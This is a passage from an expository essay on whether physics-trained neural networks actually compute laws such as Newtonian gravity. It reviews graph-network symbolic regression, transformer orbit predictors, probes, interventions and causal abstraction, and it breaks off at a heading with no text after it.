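
The same thing occurs in a mild form in the recovered formulas. Cranmer and colleagues expected each message to equal a combination of force components plus an arbitrary constant b. With four particles, the node function can remove the constants by subtracting 3b, but this again works only for four particles.

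The 2019 paper tested this weakness. The researchers trained networks on systems of four or six bodies under an inverse-square law in three dimensions, then ran them on systems with more bodies. Errors rose sharply in networks whose messages had more than three components, while networks with two or three components did much better. The researchers suspected that the networks with larger messages had "cheated", for example by copying each sender's properties into the message and leaving the node function to compute the forces, but they didn't examine the networks' internals to check. Adding a body is an intervention on the input, and the result is what we would expect if messages with two or three components add up like forces. This is better evidence that the networks use force-like messages than a correlation on the training distribution.

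The argument also allows more than its conclusion suggests, because the node function takes vᵢ as an input, so the linear transformation can differ for every receiving particle. For example, it could multiply by the receiver's charge, and the network could then satisfy the argument completely and still score zero on the R² test.

### Forces or accelerations?

Dividing by the receiver's mass is another. From a bottleneck network trained on the inverse-square law in three dimensions, the search returned this formula for one message component:

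(0.021 Δx m₂ − 0.077 Δy m₂) / r³

The force between the particles is proportional to m₁m₂, but m₁, the mass of the receiver, is absent. What remains is the acceleration that particle 2 causes, so the node function does not have to divide by anything. The R² values for gravity are hard to explain unless they come from a comparison with force per unit of the receiver's mass. Masses in these simulations vary widely, so comparing accelerations with full forces would give an R² of only about 0.37, not 0.99, if the receiver's mass is independent of everything else. The 2019 paper does write the "true force" for its 1/r law without the receiver's mass.

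For springs, the message is a force. Neither the spring force nor the recovered formula depends on mass, so the node function has to divide by the receiver's mass to get the acceleration. In both the spring and gravitational cases, the edge function leaves out the receiver's mass. The claim that the network computes the pairwise force m₁m₂/r² is therefore true of the simulated system but slightly false of the network.

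Tan and colleagues noticed the missing mass when they repeated the experiment with new training runs on four-particle systems in two dimensions. They observe that an edge function that computes forces and one that computes accelerations are mathematically equivalent once the node function adjusts. This fits poorly with their claim in the main text that the right architecture makes the edge function learn only pairwise forces.

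Their replication mostly supports the original results. They recovered formulas of the right form from all eight message components they examined in the bottleneck networks, and from all eight in a new version that removes the least variable components during training until two remain. But the 2020 paper recovered no laws from standard networks, whereas Tan and colleagues got the right form from four of the eight leading components. For springs, both leading components contained only the vertical part of the force. The network predicts accurately, so the horizontal part must have reached the node function through some of the other 98 components, which the analysis did not cover. The KL results also differ in two dimensions, where the original search succeeded on 1/r and failed on 1/r², and the new one did the reverse. A single success or failure with that method is therefore weak evidence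 of what such networks generally learn.

Messages can also be energies instead of forces or accelerations. On the same simulations, Cranmer and colleagues trained another version of the network that adds up a scalar for each particle and each pair, treats the total as the system's energy, and calculates the motion from its derivatives. For charged particles, the search found a pair term of 0.0019 q₁q₂/r, which has the form of the electric potential energy, plus terms that don't affect the motion. On most systems this network was about as accurate as the L1 network. The same trajectories can be predicted from forces or energies, and here the researchers' choice of architecture determined which the network used.

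### The solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the real solar system and constrained the network far more. They trained it on 30 years of NASA positions and velocities for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) and tested it on the next three years.

The network's design includes much of mechanics. The edge function receives only the displacement between two bodies and a number for each body. It runs once per pair, and the second body gets the same message with its sign reversed, which is Newton's third law. The network then adds up the messages to each body and divides by that body's number, with no learned node function. This is Newton's second law, with the number as the mass. Random rotations during training push the network to treat all directions alike. The network had to learn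 how the interaction depends on distance and on the two numbers. It also had to learn the numbers themselves, except the Sun's, which was fixed at 1 to set the scale.

The fitted formula was Newton's law, −G M₁M₂/r² along the line between the bodies. The learned masses were off by about 9% on average. When the researchers replaced the edge function with the formula and relearned the masses, the average error fell to about 1.6%.

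In this design, reading the messages as forces is much safer. For example, the third law requires the messages to be equal and opposite, which rules out accelerations, because the Earth accelerates the Moon about 81 times as much as the Moon accelerates the Earth. The predictions are correct only if the messages are forces and the two learned numbers differ by a factor of 81.

The sender's-position trick fails too. Each message depends on only two bodies, so if one body moves and the others stay still, the only term that changes in each other body's sum is the message from the body that moved. That message has to change exactly as the true force does, or the predicted acceleration will be wrong. A message can therefore differ from the true force only by a constant, and the constants in each sum must cancel out.

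That reasoning assumes accurate predictions for a wide variety of arrangements, and the solar system provides only some of them. Most of the pulls between its 465 pairs of bodies, such as that of a small moon of Saturn on Mercury, are far too weak to affect the predictions, so the network's messages for those pairs could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Lemos and colleagues found a sign of this in the masses, which were least accurate for the bodies with the least influence on others.

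So the network does compute with forces, but largely because its designers wrote in the addition, the division and the third law. It learned the inverse-square dependence on distance from the data. Even there, the formula does not fully describe the edge function. Orbits calculated with the network drift from the real ones after several months, while orbits calculated with the formula stay accurate for longer, so the two must give different forces.

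In *Learning physics-consistent particle interactions*, Han, Kammer and Fink (2022) made a similar choice for particle systems in general, replacing the learned node function with a fixed physics calculation. In the paper's preprint, they attribute discrepancies in the original design's results to not constraining the output space enough. The same lack of constraint lets the original networks move masses and charges between the edge and node functions.

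### A formula that outperforms its network

The gap between formula and network is easiest to measure in a problem where nobody knew the right answer. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and Cranmer and colleagues trained an L1 network to predict how dense the surroundings of a halo are from the masses, positions and velocities of nearby halos. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 of them. Only one of the 100 message components varied noticeably. Fitting formulas to the edge and node functions and combining them gave

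δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where δᵢ is the excess density around halo i, M is mass, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos and the Cs are constants. Its average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, which makes a neighbour's contribution almost constant out to a certain distance and close to zero beyond it. The new formula therefore does much the same as the hand-designed one, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius, but with a softer edge and a different correction for the halo's own mass.

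The researchers then retrained the network without the densest fifth of the halos (those with δ above 1) and extracted a formula again. It had the same form. They refitted its constants to the training data and tested both on the halos they had left out:

| | Error on training data | Error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

From the training data to the densest halos, the network's error more than doubles and the formula's rises by a tenth. Cranmer and colleagues count this in favour of symbolic models, and for predicting dark matter it is. But, as with the Lorenz system, a formula that avoids its network's errors can't fully describe the network. The errors in the table let us calculate a minimum difference between the two. The network's error on a halo can't exceed the formula's error plus the difference between their outputs,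 so on the densest halos the outputs differ by at least 0.142 − 0.0892 = 0.053 on average. On the training data, where the network is more accurate than the formula, they differ by at least 0.018. The network has fitted something there that the formula omits, which could be a real pattern or noise.

Cranmer and colleagues note that the network probably fails on dense halos because networks of this kind are built from linear pieces and continue in straight lines outside their training data. The refitting widens the gap further, because the tested formula takes only its form from the network and gets its constants from the halos.

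Later work in cosmology also uses fitted formulas to infer what a network computes. In *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) trained a graph network to estimate the universe's matter density from halos, then fitted formulas to the network's parts. The formulas were about as accurate as the network. Because they use the relative speeds of close pairs, Shao and colleagues conclude that the network does too. This is a sensible hypothesis, but similar accuracy doesn't establish it. A more direct test would be to scramble the speeds of close pairs in the input and measure how much the network's estimates worsen.

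### How strong is the case without interventions?

Jespersen (2026) writes in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* that the physically intuitive workings of graph networks make them more interpretable than other deep-learning designs. The design helps because it gives researchers a place to look for a pairwise quantity, but the width of the messages matters at least as much. The standard networks have the same design, and their leading message components have an R² below 0.04.

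There is good evidence that the bottleneck networks compute with forces. Everything the node function receives about the other particles comes through two or three numbers, so when those numbers match the force (or the acceleration) with an R² of 1.000, the network has no other way to get the answer. This is much stronger evidence than finding a force among thousands of activations, where the network might not use it. The evidence is weaker for charges, because an R² of 0.947 leaves about 5% of the variation unexplained, and the node function may be using that remainder. As with any fitted component, the steps inside the edge function remain unknown, including whether its two hidden layers ever compute r².

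Nobody appears to have tested these networks by changing the messages themselves. Cranmer, Lemos and their colleagues came closest when they replaced the edge function with a formula, but they also refitted constants or masses. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) defines a cleaner operation, in which one message is changed while the sender and all the other messages stay the same. It warns that the result means little unless something determines what a given change in the message represents. In a bottleneck network, the linear fit to the forces can do this by giving the change in the message that corresponds to, for example, one extra unit of force to the right.

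For a spring network, adding that change to any incoming message should increase the receiver's rightward acceleration by 1/m, regardless of the sender or the other messages. A network that sends positions would also pass this test, because its node function also sums the incoming messages. A second test, which can distinguish the two, holds all the messages fixed and changes only the position that the node function receives. The acceleration should stay the same if the messages are spring forces, since it depends only on the net force and the mass, but it will change if they are positions, because the node function subtracts 3xᵢ.

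*A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) presents a tool for making this kind of comparison in physics-informed networks. The tool matches a network's internal values to physical variables such as mass or damping, changes those internal values, and compares the effect on the output with the effect the physics predicts.

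## Can a network predict orbits without using the law of gravity?

A network can in principle predict orbits without using the law of gravity, because astronomers did. Kepler used ellipses to predict where planets would be decades before Newton explained the ellipses with a force. The graph networks that yielded force laws had pairwise messages and sums built into them, but a *transformer*, the design behind language models, does not. It predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it, using whatever method it learned in training.

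In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits and concluded that it had learned piecemeal rules of thumb instead of Newtonian mechanics. Their experiments give much more evidence about how the network handles new tasks than about how it predicts orbits.

### An accurate orbit predictor

The transformer has 109 million weights. It learned from 10 million simulated sequences containing a total of 20 billion *tokens* (individual items). Each sequence describes a star with up to ten planets and lists their positions at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, so the transformer predicts a position by choosing a bin for each coordinate.

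On held-out systems, the predictions have an R² above 0.9999. Their mean squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

The simulation ignores the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit is an ellipse. The researchers generated the positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time without calculating a force. A method that never uses a force can therefore predict these data perfectly, so we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the network uses one.

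### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues treat a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks) as a learning algorithm that takes a small dataset D and returns a prediction function m_D. For the transformer, this means *fine-tuning*, which continues training the network's weights on D. Many functions fit a small dataset, and the ones an algorithm tends to return are its *inductive bias*. They reason that a network that has learned how a system works should tend to return functions of the system's *state*. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

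Their simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, stay" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they share a state. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled sequences and look at its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random datasets and calculate two scores. Writing φ(x) for the state that sequence x leads to:

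- *Respecting state*: R-IB = the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)
- *Distinguishing state*: D-IB = 1 − the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

A network that always answers 0 gets a perfect first score but fails the second. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the five-position line, the transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68, even though its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

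Orbital states are continuous, so the researchers made 100 small datasets whose outputs were linear functions of the state. They compared the fine-tuned networks' predictions with those of an "oracle" that was given the state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

It is less clear whether low scores matter in practice. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on the board game Othello, and report that those with better scores transfer better to new questions about the board. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report its correlations with accuracy on three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without giving their signs. The correlations recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks are nearly the same size but negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to be less accurate.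 They are also negative among the five pretrained networks alone.

The transformer shows the same mismatch. Pretraining on Othello games lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62 and left its R-IB at about 0.7. Yet pretraining also raised its accuracy at judging which colour has more tiles from 75% to 96%.

### Five samples, five formulas

The researchers then asked for a specific Newtonian quantity. They fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the force vectors on the planets of our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training data, and the predictions were poor. Next they fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated two-body systems, and used PySR to fit formulas to its predictions. The inputs to the formulas were the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r. They did this for five samples of 1,000 points, each standing for a different galaxy:

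| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer "extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample".

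The table doesn't support that conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, the five samples are random draws from one test set, and the predictions all come from one fine-tuned network. That network computes a single function, and its prediction for a point doesn't depend on which sample the point ends up in. The five formulas more likely differ because no short formula fits the predictions well, so chance differences between the samples determine which poor fit comes out best for each sample.

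The formulas look like failed fits, since a network is unlikely to calculate forces in the ways they describe. Planets in the simulation have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass. If m₁ is in solar masses, the formula for galaxy 2 is therefore constant to within a few millionths, and 1/m₁ in the formula for galaxy 4 is at least 1,000. Changing the planet's mass by 1% would then shift the angle inside the sine by at least 10 radians, or more than one and a half cycles.

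The oracle is a lookup table. For each new point, it finds the two training points with the most similar states and predicts from their forces. It never multiplies masses or computes an inverse square, yet PySR recovered Newton's law from it all five times. So PySR's results show only whether a model's force predictions were accurate, which the oracle's were and the transformer's were not.

Some of that inaccuracy may arise because the transformer wasn't given the planet's mass, m₁. The force depends on m₁, but m₁ is almost impossible to infer from the positions, because a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier star. The oracle was given m₁ directly. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, but the transformer would then have had to memorise a constant for each of 1,000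 systems.

In a second, fairer experiment, the researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, where the motion of both bodies does reveal the masses. PySR returned m₁/e^r, which is still wrong. So hidden masses can't fully explain the wrong formulas, and the finding that these networks adapt badly to predicting forces still holds.

It is still a finding about adaptation, because fine-tuning changes the weights and trains the network to output something new. If the fine-tuned network predicts forces badly, the original network may never have computed a force, or it may have computed one that fine-tuning failed to use or overwrote. A formula fitted to those bad predictions can't distinguish between these cases or show how the original network made its good predictions.

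In a small test in the same paper, the researchers gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. These 2025 models could all state Newton's law if asked, so failing this kind of test doesn't show that a model lacks the law.

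### Why test behaviour?

Vafa and colleagues did not look inside the network because the internals of large networks are hard to understand and may not show how a network will behave on new data. Another reason was that people use foundation models for new tasks, so how a network adapts matters in its own right.

They also distrust probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. Probes may read several different descriptions of the state from the same activations, and can't show which one the network uses. The results also depend on how the experimenter describes the state. In Othello, for example, a probe works better if it labels tiles as "mine" and "yours" than as black and white. The inductive bias probe avoids this because it only tests whether two inputs share a state.

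These are good reasons for studying adaptation, and the paper states that a learning algorithm is a different subject from a fixed network. But its summary, that the model "has recovered piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model", makes this difference easy to forget. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites the study as showing that such models "consistently fail to internalise Newtonian mechanics". The study can't have shown that, because Vafa and colleagues didn't examine the orbit network's internal activations.

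### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the pretrained network's weights, and trained a linear probe to read the force from one of its later layers. On systems outside the training range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. In the neurons that fine-tuning changed most, speed and distance from the star became harder to read, while mass did not.

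They blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the solar-system experiment, which had only one star, but not the five formulas. According to Vafa and colleagues, the fine-tuning data for those formulas came from systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

The equations that Internò and colleagues recovered are less impressive than the correlation. They ran symbolic regression on the probe's readings, and the formula they rank best is 0.1/r² plus a sine term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. They treat the sine term as residual noise. In Newton's law both masses multiply 1/r², but in this formula neither does. Of the two other formulas they list, 1/(1/r + 1.16) makes gravity grow stronger with distance, and the other does the same over most of the range. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide information that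 was there before. It is weak evidence that the network had found the inverse-square law, and it provides no evidence that the network used such a law.

Taxi routes provide a clearer case of behaviour misleading researchers. In 2024 Vafa and other colleagues trained transformers to predict taxis' turns in Manhattan, then reconstructed the street map that the outputs implied. The map contained so many impossible streets that they judged the transformers to be very far from learning the real one. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the transformer trained on random walks and could read the taxi's current intersection from its activations almost perfectly. They then edited the activations to "teleport" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. The transformer chose the correct final move in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the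 edits used random intersections.

That network had a good map but sometimes failed to track its position during long, unfamiliar trips, because the codes for different intersections overlap. When the researchers reinforced the code for the correct intersection, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The conclusion drawn from behaviour holds up better for some of the other taxi networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of intersections in one trained on shortest routes. So bad behaviour sometimes does mean a bad map, but they had to look inside the networks to tell the two cases apart.

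### Ellipses or forces?

If the orbit network doesn't use the law of gravity, it might be doing what Kepler did. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues explore this possibility in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which has the same main title as Li, Ji and Zhang's 2022 study of Mars. The two procedures that Liu and colleagues consider could work as follows.

A Newtonian network would take the last two positions, work out the acceleration a from the distance to the star, and step forward in time:

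next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + a(Δt)²

A Keplerian network would predict orbits without calculating a force. It would fit an ellipse to all the positions so far, find the planet's place on it, and move the planet along the curve. It also needs a rule for how far the planet moves in a given time, such as Kepler's law that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

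Liu and colleagues changed three things about the training:

- *Continuous coordinates.* With 7,000 bins, the network starts out with no information about which bins are neighbours. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, a linear readout of position from the codes for the bins had an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead.
- *Noise.* Networks with continuous coordinates tend to drift off course, because each prediction becomes an input to the next and the errors build up. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made them more robust.
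- *Context length.* This is the number of past positions that the network can see. Newton's law needs only two, so the researchers compared networks that saw 2 positions with networks that saw 100.

They call the poor map of positions a "deal breaker" because a network needs distances to work out gravity. That seems too strong. The network with the poor map still predicts positions extremely well, so its later layers must somehow recover the positions. Internò and colleagues could also read the force from a late layer of a similar network.

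The first two changes improved the predictions, but only the third produced a network with precise force readings. Liu and colleagues measured this with linear probes for the force (its size and both components) and for the ellipse (its two half-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest approach to the star). They took the best R² from any layer:

| Positions the network can see | Force | Ellipse |
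|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Context lengths in between gave intermediate results. The long-context networks also predicted better, which the researchers attribute to a fitted ellipse being less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. If they are right, a scientist choosing between the networks on accuracy would pick the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one.

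Each probe shows only that a quantity can be read from the network, which may not use that quantity to make its prediction. By the stepping formula above, the acceleration is roughly a linear combination of the next position and the last two. A linear probe can therefore read an approximate force from any layer that holds those three positions, whatever method produced the prediction. The approximation is poor close to the star, where a planet moves a long way in one step, so it could account for a good part of an R² of 0.9 but probably not for an R² of 0.999.

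This also limits what we can conclude from Internò and colleagues' probe. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most about 0.83, which is lower than the force score of the network that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian. A network that fits ellipses could therefore pass Internò and colleagues' test.

The remedy also depends on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' data, where every star has the same mass. Two positions a known time apart are then enough to work out the next one. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varies, so a network would need a context of at least three positions to infer it.

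### Two true accounts of an orbit

Sometimes more than one law fits the data. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of a planet on a circular orbit. Gravity produces that motion, but so does a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance, if the two are equally strong at the orbit's radius. No recording of the orbit, however long or precise, can distinguish the two forces. Releasing the planet from rest at twice the radius would distinguish them immediately, because gravity there is a quarter as strong and the spring force is twice as strong.

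The orbit networks don't have this problem, because their training data include elongated ellipses. Under gravity the star sits at one focus of the ellipse, whereas under a spring-like force it would sit at the centre. The data therefore point to an inverse-square force, but it is still unclear whether the network calculates that force.

In every orbit in the data, the planet moves on an ellipse and sweeps out equal areas in equal times, as Kepler described, and accelerates towards the star in proportion to 1/r², as Newton described. Either description could still be false as an account of how a particular network predicts orbits, and knowing more about planets won't tell us which, if either, the network uses. Newton's account is deeper as physics because it explains Kepler's and covers cases that Kepler's doesn't, but that is no reason to expect a network trained only on undisturbed ellipses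 to use it.

The two accounts make different predictions if something knocks a planet off course. Suppose a network is given 100 positions, the first 90 from one ellipse and the last 10 from the new ellipse that the planet follows after a collision. A network that steps forward using the force should continue along the new ellipse, because it uses only the latest positions. One that fits a single ellipse to all 100 positions should make predictions that are pulled back towards the old orbit. Liu and colleagues did not try this test. It could not distinguish the two methods in their two-position network, because the old orbit's positions drop out of the input within two steps.

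## What evidence shows that a network uses an equation?

A collision can distinguish Newton's method from Kepler's because Newton's computes a force to find the next position, while Kepler's computes an ellipse. Any two different methods that give the same outputs must differ in their *intermediates* (the quantities they compute on the way to the answer) or in how those intermediates depend on each other. To show that a network uses an equation, researchers therefore need evidence about the network's intermediates.

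*How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) gives an example based on the line y = ax. A network receives one pair, say x₁ = 2 and y₁ = 6, and has to predict y₂ for x₂ = 5. It can divide y₁ by x₁ to get a = 3 and multiply that by x₂. Or it can divide x₂ by x₁ to get 2.5 and multiply that by y₁. Both methods give 15, but only the first computes a.

### Four kinds of evidence

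Kantamneni and colleagues write a network's computation as Y = g(X, I), where X is the input, Y the output, g the method and I the intermediate. They propose four signs that a network uses g, from weakest to strongest:

1. A probe can read I from the activations.
2. Networks that encode I better also predict better.
3. I explains most of the variation in some layer's activations.
4. Changing I to a new value I′ inside the network changes the output from g(X, I) to g(X, I′).

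The first sign is weak because a network may not use what a probe can read, as with the orbit networks. A probe's score also depends on the type of probe and its training data, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains. A powerful enough probe could compute *a* from *x* and *y* by itself.

The second sign is a correlation that network size might explain. Larger networks in the study encoded *a* more strongly, and they may also predict better for other reasons. For the third sign, the researchers reverse the probe to predict the activations from the intermediate quantity. They reason that a network is unlikely to devote a layer to a quantity it doesn't use, and call this weak causal evidence.

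Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, would classify it differently. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals, where evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on the rung above. The first three signs are associations, because nobody has changed anything. An intervention shows that changing a quantity changes the output under the conditions tested, but not that the researchers have found the whole mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of input.

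Counterfactual claims are about what a network would have output for a particular input if something inside it had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider most of these claims unverifiable without controlled data. Anyone can rerun a network on the same input with different activations, but it is hard to know what the change means. To find out what an orbit network would have predicted for a heavier star, a researcher first has to know which change to the activations represents a heavier star.

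Kantamneni and colleagues tested for the fourth sign in 25 small transformers trained on y = ax. They overwrote activations to set a to 0.5 for every series of points, then inferred from the outputs which value of a the network was using. The intervention succeeded in 4 networks, partly succeeded in 5 and failed in 16. In two of the partial successes, the outputs reflected both 0.5 and −0.5, as we would expect if those networks stored a².

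The 16 failures don't show that those networks never compute a. They may use the other method, or their later layers could recompute a from the original points, which are still in the input, and undo the change. A successful intervention is therefore much more informative than a failed one.

### When does an activation represent something?

Philosophers have long discussed what makes a state inside a system represent something instead of merely correlating with it. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turns their answers into tests for neural networks. Harding divides a network at some layer, so that the earlier part produces activations and the later part turns them into an output. The activations represent a property if they meet three conditions:

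- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the network uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly for some input.

For example, the property could be the frequency of a mass on a spring, in a network that predicts the mass's motion. The network meets the first condition if a probe can read the frequency from its activations, and the second if removing that information makes the predictions worse. It meets the third if the activations can be changed to represent a frequency of 2 when the true frequency is 1, so that the later layers predict a faster oscillation.

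Harding includes misrepresentation to explain failures. In one imagined case, the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a direct test of the condition, in which researchers copy activations from an input that has a property into a run on an input that lacks it, then check whether the network treats the second input as having the property. Beckmann and colleagues ran a similar test when they "teleported" a taxi.

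Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical information condition but leaves out misrepresentation, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. That may be right for a definition, but misrepresentation is the most useful of the three conditions as a test, because it predicts a specific wrong answer, while removing information predicts only that the answers will get worse.

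Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that whether a network misrepresents something can depend on how we describe the network. Suppose a network handles frequencies up to 5 correctly but treats every higher frequency as 5. We could say that it represents the frequency and gets high ones wrong, or that it represents "the frequency or 5, whichever is smaller" and never gets it wrong. The first description is simpler and names a quantity in the physicist's equation, but only the second predicts what the network will do at a frequency of 7.

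### Causal abstraction

Harding's conditions apply to one property at a time, but an equation relates several quantities. Researchers can test a whole method at once using *causal abstraction*. They write the method as a short program with named variables and match each variable to a place in the network. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the program always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

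The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network computes S = x + y at some location and then adds z. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at that location. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), replacing the activations at that location with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, the network returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

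These numbers don't establish that the location holds x + y, because the network would also return 12 if the location held y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z. Copying from (4, 6, 9) instead would give 13 for x + y, 16 for y + z and 15 for x + z. The full test avoids such coincidences because it requires the program and the network to agree for every pair of inputs. With three digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. For larger problems, researchers can test only a sample.

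Formally, let N be the network and H the program. N[i] is the network after an intervention i, and Run(N[i]) is the set of values that all its variables then take. A function τ translates states of the network into states of the program, and a function σ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the program. H is an abstraction of N if

τ(Run(N[i])) = Run(H[σ(i)])

for every intervention i that σ covers. In the adding example, i puts the activations from (4, 6, 9) at the chosen location, σ(i) sets S to 10, and both sides end with an output of 13.

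Trained networks rarely satisfy this equation exactly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also defines *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the program give the same output. In the special case where we copy activations only between runs on the same input, nothing changes, and the measure reduces to agreement between outputs, which is behavioural faithfulness.

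Trained networks also rarely give each variable its own neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that is given two pairs of objects and classifies whether both pairs match or both differ. The natural program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match its variables to separate sets of neurons, but they could match them to combinations of neurons found by rotating the space of activations. More freedom in choosing τ makes a match easier to find, which affects whether a network has only one correct account.

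Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge how two sentences are logically related. A known procedure had produced the correct answers by comparing the sentences phrase by phrase. A BERT network scored 88% on new examples, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the structure of that procedure. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46% and showed no such structure. The hypothesis tested on the networks was the same procedure that had generated the data, so it described how the correct answers were produced and, in part, how BERT computed its own.

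### Two exact methods for a spring

The choice of intervention matters just as much for a physical equation. An undamped oscillator, such as an ideal mass on a spring, repeats the same motion forever. Let w be its frequency, in radians per unit of time, and let Δt be the time between observations. There are two exact ways to predict the next position.

The *matrix method* multiplies the current position and velocity by a two-by-two matrix, whose first row gives

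x(next) = cos(wΔt) · x(now) + [sin(wΔt)/w] · v(now)

The *two-step rule* doesn't use the velocity:

x(next) = 2cos(wΔt) · x(now) − x(previous)

Suppose Δt = π/2, the current position is 1, the velocity is 0 and the previous position was 0. These values fit an oscillator with w = 1. Since cos(π/2) = 0, both methods predict a next position of 0.

Now suppose we find where the network stores its coefficients and replace them with the ones for w = 2, leaving the positions and velocity unchanged. The cosine becomes cos(π) = −1 and the sine 0. The matrix method now gives −1 · 1 + 0 · 0 = −1, and the two-step rule gives −2 · 1 − 0 = −2.

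| | Matrix method | Two-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real oscillator with w = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same positions and velocity, coefficients for w = 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Real oscillator with w = 2 | −1 | −1 |

The last row shows why we have to intervene inside the network. If we feed in an oscillator with w = 2 that is at position 1 with velocity 0, its previous position is −1, not 0, and the two methods agree again. They disagree only when the coefficients and the previous position come from different oscillators, which never happens in real data. The two-step rule's answer of −2 is physically impossible for an oscillator that swings between −1 and 1, but it would correctly predict what a two-step network does.

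Weaker evidence couldn't separate these methods. Both need cos(wΔt), so a probe could read it from either network, and deleting it would harm both.

An output of −1 would rule out the two-step rule without proving that the network uses the matrix method. A network could also work out the amplitude of the swing and how far through its cycle the oscillator is (its phase), then advance the phase by wΔt, which also gives −1 in this example. To tell these two methods apart, we could start again with w = 1, position 0 and velocity 1, then insert the values for w = 1/2 without changing the amplitude or phase. The matrix method would give 1.41 and the phase method would give 0.71, though each intervention tests only the methods that somebody has thought of.

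### What do transformers compute for a spring?

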